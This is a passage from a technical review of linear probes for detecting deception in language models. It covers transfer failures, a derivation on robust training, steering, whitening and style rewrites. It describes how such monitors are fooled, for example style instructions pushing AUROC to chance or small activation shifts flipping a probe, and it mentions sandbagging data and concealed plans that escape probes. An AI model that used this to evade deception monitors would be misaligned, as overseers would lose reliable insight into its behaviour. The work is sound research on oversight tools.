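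We also don't know whether the better directions track deception, because a feature that happens to correlate with deception in both datasets would transfer just as well. The search picked two components for both targets that raise this doubt. According to the language model's description, one contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Liars often deny things, but honest people with nothing to admit do too. The other seems to separate talk of illness and leave from talk about projects, and the language model gave it only 3 out of 10.

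Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, so they can't say whether the model uses any of these components. They also studied only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Kumar draws a different conclusion from failed transfer. He trained probes on instructed lies, on role-play and on the MASK benchmark, in which the model contradicts its own belief, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. On the largest Gemma 3 model, the probe trained on instructed lies scored an AUROC of 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.147 on MASK. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on instructed lies and 0.222 on MASK.

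He considered whether the probes failed only because they read the wrong layer for the new data. Retraining them at the best layer for the target data made transfer slightly worse on average, by 0.028 on the largest model and 0.048 on the next largest. He concluded that the model stores different kinds of deception in separate regions, and that the separation grows with model size.

This doesn't follow from the transfer results, because a probe that had learned an accidental pattern in its training data could also fail at every layer. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe also transferred badly until they restricted the components it could use. Kumar didn't search for a similar restriction, so his results leave both explanations open.

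He also argues that deception isn't a single direction, because a probe limited to the top principal component reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe using five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. But a logistic regression on five components still produces one weighted sum, which is one direction in the original space. The result shows that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

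A single-author forum report from 2026 found similar failures in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used probes trained on the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging data released with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original study. When probes were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Role-play probes did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

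With values that far below 0.5, the probe must be responding to something that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. Format is a plausible explanation, since the role-play data consist of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model gave nearly perfect results within the sandbagging data, which also suggests an easy shortcut.

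The report deserves less weight than the other studies. It has had no formal review, and the small models processed answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of producing their own. The results also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. On Llama-3.1-8B, the role-play probe scored 0.157 on sandbagging in this report, but 0.606 for Yoo and Skapars, who read a later layer and used a different set of labelled examples. In a follow-up, the author reported that one result changed when the activations were averaged differently.

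Training on a model's own lies doesn't solve the problem by itself. Anthropic elicited lies from open models in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie seen in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. A fine-tuned model can use far more than one direction in its activations, so the limits of linear probes can't be the whole explanation. The gap could come from features that correlate with lying within each setting, or from real differences between types of lie.

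Successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one of three subjects detected lies about the other two with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But all the lies used the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template.

### Large changes and small shifts

None of these studies shows that a probe is sensitive to small shifts in the activation. They changed the phrasing, the task or the kind of lie, which may move the activation a long way. Showing fragility in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues would require finding the smallest shift that reverses the probe's classification and comparing it with the typical spread of the activations.

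In many of the errors, the score stays too high after the harm or the attack is removed, as with cleaned requests, clean twins and look-alikes. This is the opposite of fragility, where the score changes when it should stay the same. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and found that cleaned and harmful requests lay close together. If they are also close in the full space, which such a plot can't establish, the probe would have to become more sensitive to the small difference between them, and training it to ignore all small shifts would work against this.

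The components listed by Yoo and Skapars support the same conclusion, though only indirectly. Of the 15 components that mattered most to the role-play probe, 14 were among the 27 with the greatest variance. Of the 35 listed for the searches on all three targets, only 7 were among those 27. A random choice from the 100 candidates would give about 9, so the search didn't particularly favour low-variance components, but the original probe clearly favoured high-variance ones. By Goh's formula, a small shift more easily reverses a component along which the activations vary little, so the components that transferred were mostly more fragile than the ones that misled the probe.

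## Whether robust training turns a probe towards the direction the model uses

In Marks and Tegmark's 2023 tests on LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression probe classified well but pointed in a direction that hardly affected the model's answers. If such a probe puts most of its weight on fragile features, training it to withstand small shifts in the activation should remove that weight. Would the probe then turn towards a direction that does affect the answers? Robust training of a linear probe changes only its weights w, so for simple data we can calculate exactly how their direction changes.

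### The worst shift and the robust loss

Let y be +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The margin y(w·h + b) is positive when the probe is right. As in Goh's formula, a shift of length ε straight along w, against the label, lowers the margin by ε‖w‖, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no shift of that length can do more. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·h + b) − ε‖w‖.

Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−margin)). This loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the shift that does most harm to the margin also does most harm to the loss. The robust logistic loss is the average over the training examples of

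log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + ε‖w‖)).

Robust training of a deep network requires a search for a damaging shift at every step. For a linear probe, a formula gives the worst shift directly, so robust training takes no more compute than ordinary training.

The term ε‖w‖ resembles the usual penalty on large weights, but it is inside each example's loss. It therefore has little effect on the loss for examples far on the correct side of the boundary, and a large effect for those near the boundary or on the wrong side.

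Probes are often trained on fewer examples than there are dimensions, and some probe can then usually separate the examples perfectly. If it keeps every example farther than ε from the boundary, making w ever longer drives both the ordinary loss and the robust loss towards zero, and training on either one eventually leads to the max-margin direction. Training against shifts of up to ε would then make no difference to the final direction, unless a penalty or early stopping keeps training from reaching it.

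### Where the direction goes as the shifts get longer

To see how robust training affects the direction itself, suppose we have unlimited data from two equally common classes. Their activations are Gaussian with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, a matrix describing how much the activations vary in each direction. The constant b is zero by symmetry. The derivation below does not come from a published source, so we go through each step.

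The quantity y(w·h) has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The worst shift lowers the mean by ε‖w‖ and leaves the variance alone, so the probe's accuracy under attack is

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The most robust probe maximises the fraction in the brackets.

1. Call the numerator N and write s² for wᵀΣw. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives μ − εw/‖w‖ = (N/s²)Σw.
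2. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the fraction, so we can choose the length of w that makes N/s² equal to 1. Then μ = Σw + (ε/‖w‖)w.
3. Writing λ for ε/‖w‖ and I for the identity matrix, this becomes μ = (Σ + λI)w, so **w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ**.
4. Since ε = λ‖w‖, we also have ε = ‖λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖. Along a principal direction with variance v, this expression multiplies the component of μ by λ/(v + λ), which rises with λ. Longer shifts therefore go with a larger λ.

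Robust training moves the probe direction w from the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, to the mean difference, μ. When λ is close to zero, w is close to Σ⁻¹μ, and when λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along μ. Minimising the robust logistic loss on the same data gives the same direction for the same ε, because its gradient leads to an equation of the same form.

Along each principal direction, the Fisher discriminant divides the class difference by the variance, so a direction with very little variance can get a very large weight. Adding λ to every variance caps that weight, which turns the probe. If all directions had the same variance, the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference would point in the same direction, and robust training would not turn the probe.

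The derivation holds for ε below ‖μ‖. At ε = ‖μ‖, no linear probe can do better than guessing under attack, and robust logistic regression sets all the weights to zero. The mean difference is therefore the best robust probe only in the limit as ε approaches ‖μ‖. For any smaller nonzero ε, the best direction lies between the two ends, unless they coincide.

### A noisy concept and a tidy correlate

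In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the concept and the second a correlate. Here μ = (1, 0.3), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. The concept moves the activation much farther than the correlate does, but it is noisy, so a probe that uses only the concept classifies just 84% of examples correctly. A probe that uses only the correlate classifies 99.9% correctly, because the correlate's noise is small relative to its shift.

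The Fisher discriminant is (1, 30), which lies 88° from the concept axis. The table shows how the best probe changes as we train it against longer shifts.

| Trained against shifts up to | λ | Angle from the concept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shifts of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 0 | 88° | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 84° | 99.8% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 68° | 95.5% | 65.4% |
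| 0.4 | 0.38 | 47° | 90.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 36° | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| Limit of 1.04 (mean difference) | ∞ | 17° | 86.2% | 71.5% |

Robust training looks promising in this case. The standard probe is almost perfectly accurate, but its direction almost entirely reflects something other than the concept. Robust training turns it most of the way towards the concept and lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points.

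The probe turns quite suddenly, though. Training against shifts of size ε = 0.2 turns it by only 4°, because shifts that small can't move a typical value of the correlate past the boundary. Most of the change comes once ε passes 0.3, the distance from the correlate's class mean to zero. Nobody knows where this threshold is in real activations, so a researcher who tried one small ε and saw no change in the direction might wrongly conclude that robust training has no effect.

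The probe ends up near the concept only because the concept has the larger difference in means. If we swapped the roles of the two coordinates, the same calculation would turn the probe away from the concept.

### The related theorem for Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues proved a similar result for the same pair of Gaussian classes. In their theorem, robust training learns the true mean but replaces the covariance Σ with

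½Σ + cI + √(cΣ + ¼Σ²),

where c grows with ε. (They write it as 1/λ, so their λ falls as ε grows.) The classifier's direction is the inverse of this matrix times μ. The formula adds about 2c to variances much larger than c, and about c to variances much smaller than c. In the two-coordinate example, c = 0.1 raises the variance of 1 to 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 to 0.14, and the resulting direction lies 69° from the concept.

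The two results therefore agree that robust training makes the data look more equally spread in all directions, but they differ on the exact blend because their adversaries have different goals. Ilyas and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each class, and their adversary makes each example as unlikely as possible for its own class, often by pushing it farther out rather than across the boundary. Their theorem also covers only shifts below some threshold, and it limits the average size of the shifts rather than the size of each one.

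They also prove that robust training shrinks the largest possible angle between the classifier's direction and the line between the class means. For the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a stronger result: as λ grows, the angle to the mean difference never increases, whatever μ is. Neither result involves the concept, so we need experiments on language models to find out whether turning towards the mean difference also means turning towards something the model uses.

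### Where detection and steering peak

Sadeghi and Becker measured this family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Earlier comparisons, including that of Marks and Tegmark, had mostly tested two fixed directions against each other. Sadeghi and Becker computed 13 directions from the formula, with λ between a thousandth and a thousand times τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They also included the mean difference. They added λ because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as in their data, and did not consider robustness to attack in their design.

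Each direction was used for detection on held-out texts and for steering. Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the mean-difference direction. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives each direction's steering effect relative to that of the mean difference when the two cause the same side effects on unrelated text.

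| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The pattern is very consistent, but the 60 cases are far from independent because they share three models and two datasets.

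Most of the results fit a simple account in which the model's answers respond only to the part of a push that runs along the mean difference. The probing direction at λ = τ is about 63 to 76° from the mean difference, so under this account most of the push has no effect on the answers. The push also causes somewhat fewer side effects per unit of length, but this allows it to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Using this angle and the increase in push strength, Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would peak in all six combinations at their main layer. The account predicts too little steering for sentiment and in Gemma, so other components of the push must matter there.

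The peak's exact position is much less stable than its general location. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. However, the probe's inputs contained up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the probe's inputs were the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Under these matched conditions, the sentiment direction at λ = τ steered only 22 to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, so the sentiment results looked more like those for truthfulness.

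The results for truthfulness were also unstable, but in different ways. At the main layer, no direction clearly steered better than the mean difference. At a later layer of Qwen, the direction at λ = 10τ moved the answers more than twice as far as the mean difference did, but at two late layers of Gemma, the direction at the same λ moved them slightly the wrong way. With matched texts in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds.

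The choice of steering method matters too. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activations towards a direction instead of adding it, an intermediate direction outperformed the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. They warn that this comparison is unfair because their rotation acted more strongly on the task texts for intermediate directions. So there is good reason to expect better steering at a larger λ than the one that detects best, but not to choose any particular λ.

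### What this implies for robust training

Based on the derivation and the measurements, robust training should make a linear probe steer better because it raises λ, but it would also make the probe detect worse on ordinary data once λ passes the value that is best for detection. With limited data, that value is near τ rather than zero, so λ can rise to about τ without hurting detection. A well-chosen penalty on the probe's weights may already provide this part of the increase.

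Beyond that point, robust training can make the probe much less accurate. In Gemma, the mean difference still changed the model's answers but was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Robust training that went all the way to the mean difference would give an overseer a direction that affects the model but has no practical value as a monitor.

Robust training might also need very long shifts to turn a probe to the direction the model uses. In the two-coordinate example, τ is about 0.5. A probe with λ = τ is the best one against shifts of 0.45. A probe with λ = 10τ is the best one against shifts of 0.89, but it is then right only 57% of the time. Real activations have thousands of dimensions with very uneven variances, so the figures will be different. Still, the directions that steer best may be the best probes only against attacks that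 no linear probe can withstand.

None of these experiments involved robustly training a probe, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't study deception. For deception probes, the link between robust training and a stronger causal effect is therefore an inference from a formula for Gaussian data and from measurements of directions that researchers computed without an adversary. They caution that their results concern this family of directions, not trained probes, because a trained probe can tend towards the max-margin direction when examples are few. One could test the link directly by training deception probes against shifts of several lengths, then steering with each at a strength that produces equal side effects.

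Even the mean difference doesn't always have a causal effect. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model drops a correct answer after a user objects from cases where it keeps it. They computed the mean difference within each question so that question difficulty couldn't cause the contrast. Then they removed this direction from the activations at every layer.

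In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, removing it cut the rate of dropped answers by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, the rate rose by 1.4 points after removal, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to +4.8. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts its causal relevance. That seems too strong, because the intervals for the two models overlap. But the Llama result does show that a mean difference can detect a behaviour moderately well even when removing that direction has no measurable effect on the behaviour. The most robust probes in the family may therefore not be the ones that best match the direction the model uses.

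### Ignoring what the model ignores

Robust training treats all shifts of the same length alike, although some may affect the model much more than others. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead calculated how much a small movement in each direction would change the model's next-token probabilities. They tested 50 concepts in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sensitivity was concentrated in a small number of directions, with medians ranging from roughly 23 to 47 across the models, or about 1% of the dimensions.

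Both kinds of concept direction, linear probes and mean differences, overlapped only partly with the directions to which the model's output was sensitive. The output was 37.6% more sensitive to movement along a linear probe than along a random direction, and 90.4% more sensitive to movement along the mean difference. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's results and suggests that they occur because a probe puts some weight on directions that help to predict the label but have little effect on the rest of the model's computation.

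Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 most sensitive directions. They steered with these "causal probes" and had a language model score the resulting text for the concept and for fluency. Compared with ordinary probes, the causal probes raised the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference.

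We can describe this restriction as robust training with a different perturbation set. Suppose an adversary can shift the activation any distance, but only in directions outside the sensitive 128. It can then push a linear probe with any weight in those directions to any score, so only probes with no weight there are robust. These shifts barely affect the model's output, so they seem a better counterpart to image changes that people don't notice than shifts limited only by length.

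However, the restriction could remove information that a deception monitor needs. Shafran and Geva chose the directions by their effect on the current token and the next seven. A model with a concealed plan might represent it in a way that doesn't affect the output until much later, and a probe restricted to those directions could miss the plan.

Their results also raise doubt about whether the model uses a single direction. They calculated the direction that would most promote a given concept in each of several contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to one another. In later layers they were more alike, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction that was best in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept in another. If the same is true of deception, then even with robust training,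 a fixed probe direction can at best match what the model uses on average.

### A good detector can be a poor lever

The main objection to using steering as a test is that, to read a concept accurately, a probe may need to put weight on things unrelated to it. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014, and Sadeghi and Becker apply it to activations. A linear detector's weights can be used to extract a signal from the data, but steering depends on how the data change when the signal changes, which the weights don't show.

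Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the concept's value, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second coordinate is one tenth of the same noise. A probe with weights (1, −10) cancels the noise, so its score always equals the concept's value and its accuracy is 100%. But the probe's direction is 84° from the first coordinate's axis. If the model reads the concept from the first coordinate, a push along the probe's direction has only about a tenth of the effect of an equally long push along that axis.

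This probe is also fragile, since a shift of just over 0.1 in the right direction reverses its classification. Robust training would reduce the weight on the second coordinate and turn the probe towards the mean difference, (1, 0). The probe would steer better and withstand larger shifts, but its accuracy would fall to 84% at the mean difference because it would no longer remove the noise.

This case looks like the earlier one with the tidy correlate on all the usual measurements. In both, the standard probe classifies almost perfectly, lies more than 80° from the concept and fails under small shifts, and robust training brings it closer to the direction that steers. But robust training removes a correlate from the probe in the earlier case and a useful correction in this one. Better steering therefore doesn't show whether robust training has made a probe more faithful.

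A probe's weights can be converted into an activation pattern, the direction in which activations tend to move as the score rises. Haufe and colleagues' formula does this by multiplying the weights by the overall covariance of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker show that for the Fisher discriminant the result always points along the mean difference. The conversion can therefore provide a better direction for steering, but it can't distinguish extra probe weights that exploit a correlate from those that cancel noise, because the result is the same in both cases.

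Transfer to new data is more informative. If the noise in the second coordinate stopped matching the noise in the first, the noise-cancelling probe's accuracy would drop from 100% to 76%. If the match reversed, so that the probe doubled the noise, accuracy would still be 69%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% as long as the noise is independent of the label. By contrast, if the tidy correlate in the earlier example reversed, accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 0.6%.

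Failed noise cancellation is therefore a poor explanation for results far below chance, such as those von Klinski and colleagues found when the correct answer was the disobedient one. A correlate whose relationship with the label had reversed explains them much better. Either explanation remains possible for probes that merely get worse on new data.

Steering can also be weak because of the context rather than the direction. Shafran and Geva found that when the words expressing a concept were either very unlikely or already nearly certain, steering along the concept's mean-difference direction had 95% less effect than in favourable contexts. In contexts where the direction was badly aligned with the concept, steering could suppress the concept. A researcher who steers with a deception probe on prompts that give the model little opportunity to deceive may see almost no change, even if the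 probe tracks deception well.

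## Whether robust training can favour the wrong feature

When the concept was noisy and the correlate had little noise, training against small shifts turned the probe most of the way towards the concept. But the calculation used only the means and variances of the two coordinates, so if the correlate were the noisy one and the concept had little noise, the same training would turn the probe most of the way towards the correlate.

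### The same numbers with the names exchanged

Suppose the first coordinate is role-play and the second is deception. Role-play shifts the activation by a large amount that varies a lot from text to text, while deception shifts it by a small but very consistent amount. The class means are still ±(1, 0.3) and the variances 1 and 0.01. The Fisher discriminant, (1, 30), is now only 2° from the deception direction, so ordinary training with plenty of data finds that direction almost exactly.

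The table shows how robust training affects this probe. The third column gives its accuracy on new data where role-play goes with honesty instead of deception. The last column gives the result of the same test in the earlier example, where the second coordinate is the correlate that reverses.

| Trained against shifts up to | Angle from the concept | Accuracy if the correlate reverses | Same test in the earlier example |
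|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 2° | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 6° | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.3 | 22° | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.4 | 43° | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 54° | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| Limit of 1.04 (mean difference) | 73° | 18.2% | 81.8% |

Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with the usual measurements, because the data are the same and only the names differ. They would see the same improvement in robustness whether the probe had become much more faithful or much less faithful.

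We can state the condition exactly when the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. The most robust probe gives each coordinate the weight μ/(v + λ), where μ is half the distance between the class means, v is the variance within a class, and λ grows with the length of the shifts. The ratio of the first weight to the second is therefore

(μ₁/μ₂) × (v₂ + λ)/(v₁ + λ).

The second factor rises with λ whenever v₁ is larger than v₂, so a correlate gains weight relative to the concept if it varies more within the classes. As the shifts get longer, the ratio of the weights approaches μ₁/μ₂, and the correlate ends up with the larger weight if it also separates the class means by more. Neither result depends on what the coordinates represent.

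Nobody has measured these quantities for deception and its correlates in general. But the components that misled Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe mostly had high variance, so that case looks more like the swapped example than the original.

### Recognisable features and backgrounds

Much of the hope that robust classifiers learn meaningful features comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treated robust training as a way to push a network towards the kinds of features people use. They compared the activations just before the output in ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

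In one test, they altered a photograph until its activation matched that of a second, unrelated photograph. The altered picture still looked like the first one when they used the ordinary network, but it came to resemble the second when they used the robust network, even if the second showed a kind of object absent from the training data. In another test, they altered images to raise a single entry of the activation. This produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, in the robust network, but often produced patterns with no obvious meaning in the ordinary one.

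These results are striking, but they only show that people can recognise the features. People can just as easily recognise features that don't define the class, such as a lake behind a bird.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that robust training can increase a classifier's reliance on such backgrounds. They began with a linear regression problem where the answer depends only on "core" features, while "spurious" features are correlated with the core ones but add no information. With unlimited data, ordinary regression gives the spurious features no weight, but robust training can give them some.

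For example, if a core feature and a spurious feature are almost always equal, a model with weights (1, 0) and a model with weights (0.5, 0.5) make nearly the same predictions. The first weight vector has length 1 and the second has length 0.71, so a shift of length ε can change the first model's prediction by up to ε, but the second's by only up to 0.71ε. Spreading the weight makes the model harder to attack, but also makes it rely on a feature that may stop being informative.

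The effect depends on how we limit the adversary. If the adversary can change every feature by up to ε, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so spreading the weight across features doesn't reduce it. But if the spurious feature has three times the scale, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone makes the same predictions, and the damage falls to a third. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robust training increased reliance on spurious features when the limit was on the length of the shift or the total size of the changes, but with a limit on the change to each feature, it did so only when the spurious features had the larger scale.

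They then examined twenty robust image classifiers, half trained against changes of limited overall size and half against changes of limited size per pixel. Using ImageNet-9, a test set of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, they compared each classifier's accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with its accuracy on backgrounds from random classes. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than they did for an ordinary classifier in nine of the ten classifiers trained against changes of limited overall size, and in five of the ten trained against per-pixel changes. One robust ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

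Moayeri and colleagues' test on Waterbirds comes closer to probing, because they kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. This dataset places water birds and land birds on backgrounds that match the bird in 95% of the training images. All ten networks in the first group and six in the second had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. However, only the networks had robust training, not the linear classifiers.

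Robust classifiers are less accurate in general, which could exaggerate such gaps. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues tested classifiers on noisy and blurred images, where the background still predicts the class, and found that accuracy stayed roughly proportional to ordinary accuracy. On photographs of household objects in unfamiliar settings, the accuracy of robust classifiers fell below that proportion. This suggests that the extra loss comes from breaking the correlation between background and class, not from a general weakness.

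In a last experiment, CIFAR-10 images were tinted red or green so that the colour helped to predict the class. The more reliable the colour was, the better the classifiers withstood attack, provided the colour was equally reliable in the test images. So a spurious feature can make a classifier more robust, and fragility does not always come from spurious features.

The two image studies are compatible. Ordinary classifiers use many fine patterns that people can't see, and robust training makes them rely more on large ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that people recognise large patterns more easily, but a large pattern may be the background. Robust training should therefore help when the misleading features are small and hurt when they are large. However, Moayeri and colleagues' theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which they acknowledge may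 not hold in practice.

### Taking away the advantage of size

If the misleading features are large, a researcher can try to remove the advantage their size gives them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do this by whitening the activations before fitting a probe. Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction.

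Even without robust training, probes tend to favour large features, because researchers usually penalise large weights. In the two-coordinate example, the variance of both classes combined is 2 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. To give its score a standard deviation of 1, a probe needs a weight of 0.71 on the first coordinate or 3.16 on the second. A penalty on the squared weight is twenty times larger for the second. Holstege and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has a similar preference, and that whitening removes it in both cases.

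Whitening requires estimating the variances, which is difficult with few examples and many dimensions. Some directions then appear to have almost no variance, and whitening would inflate the noise along them. Holstege and colleagues adjust each estimated variance to limit this problem.

They first tried whitening on synthetic data. In the 1,000 training examples, a correlate five times as large as the concept matched the label 90% of the time, and many other coordinates were pure noise. A standard probe used the correlate for most examples and the noise to memorise the rest, so it did poorly on test data where the correlate was uninformative. With whitening, the probe was almost perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still did far better than the standard probe when there were more. For large samples with more noise coordinates than examples, their formula predicts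 that the concept contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the correlate about 0.02.

Holstege and colleagues then used three benchmarks in which a known correlate usually matches the label. They measured accuracy on the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and correlate.

- **Waterbirds.** Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images.
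- **CelebA.** The probe detects blond hair in photographs of faces, and the correlate is gender. Whitening again gave a significant improvement.
- **MultiNLI.** The probe judges how one sentence relates to another, and the correlate is the presence of a negation word. The change was not significant.

They suggest that whitening didn't help with MultiNLI, the only one of the three benchmarks that uses language, because negation words may not produce large-variance features. Whitening relies on the misleading features having large variance. None of the experiments involved deception, so it is unknown whether whitening would help a deception probe.

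On Waterbirds, robust training of the network widened the gap between backgrounds, while whitening improved accuracy on the worst group. These results follow because the two methods conflict directly. To measure how much a probe relies on large features, Holstege and colleagues divide the variance of its score by the squared length of its weights. This ratio is the square of s/‖w‖ from Goh's formula, and a low value means the probe is fragile. Whitening lowered the ratio on all three benchmarks, so a whitened probe should be easier to fool with a small shift, unless its correlation with the label rises enough to compensate.

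Whitening before robust training is one way to try to get both benefits. For two Gaussian classes, the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference point the same way after whitening, so robust training would not change the probe's direction. In the exchanged example, the probe would keep pointing at deception.

But this works only because whitening has changed the perturbation set. A shift of a given length in whitened activations corresponds to a long shift along directions where the original activations vary a lot, and a very short one where they vary little. In the exchanged example, hiding a typical lie takes a shift of 0.3 along the deception coordinate, which is three within-class standard deviations, so a limit of one or two would exclude it. Excluding it is reasonable if the main concern is ordinary changes in wording, which rarely move the activation that far in that direction, but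 much less reasonable if someone is searching for an input that fools the probe.

Whitening can fail too. In the earlier example with the noisy concept and the tidy correlate, it would leave the probe pointing at the correlate.

### Robustness to writing style

The perturbation set can also consist of all rewrites of an answer in another style. Kumar tested this with his probes for instructed lies in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes read the last token of each answer and reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

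He then added a style request, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate," to both the honest and the deceptive instructions. The other styles were Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. He applied the original probes without retraining them.

| Model size | Mean AUROC over eight styles | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.652 | 0.499 to 0.820 |
| 4 billion | 0.759 | 0.542 to 0.865 |
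| 12 billion | 0.609 | 0.566 to 0.672 |
| 27 billion | 0.485 | 0.429 to 0.544 |

On the largest model, the probe did no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probe had learned.

Kumar tried to repair the probes by adding answers in four of the styles to the training data, then tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Only 0.062 of the largest model's rise from 0.485 to 0.983 came from the added styles, because Kumar had selected a different layer for the second experiment, and a probe at that layer already scored 0.921 without them. The gain from the added styles on the smaller model was 0.063.

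The gain was also uneven. On the largest model, AUROC for sarcastic answers rose from 0.793 to 0.932, while AUROC for childlike and slang answers was already almost perfect. Changing the layer seems to have helped much more than adding styles, so Kumar goes too far in concluding that the weakness of probes on larger models comes entirely from narrow training data.

These results also weaken his case against a single deception direction. The improved probe is linear, so one direction separated instructed lies from honest answers in all eight styles with an AUROC of at least 0.93. This doesn't show that one direction would work for other kinds of deception, to which his probes transferred badly.

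Part of his case rests on a statistical test. He randomly flipped the signs of the differences between deceptive and honest activations, and found that no component of the real differences had more variance than in the flipped data. But if each flip reverses a whole difference vector, the vector's squared length along every direction stays the same, so the test could hardly have found such a component.

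Kumar has much stronger evidence against another possible correlate, entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token. Some researchers had suspected that deception probes really measure entropy. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a probe's score and entropy was never stronger than 0.454 in either direction. Removing the part of the activations that varies with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

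Training on several styles breaks the link between style and label but leaves a more serious correlate in place, because every deceptive example still follows an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar's standard probe responds to that instruction even when the model answers correctly.

Kumar leans towards the view that the more robust probe also detects deceptive prompts. This is only an inference, though a plausible one, and he doesn't rule out that the probe detects an intent to deceive. If he is right, the added styles produced a more robust detector of deceptive prompts. Such a detector could still help flag a model that has been instructed to deceive, but it might miss one that deceives without being told to. Kumar says that a proper test would need deception that no system prompt has induced.

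### When there are only a few examples of deception

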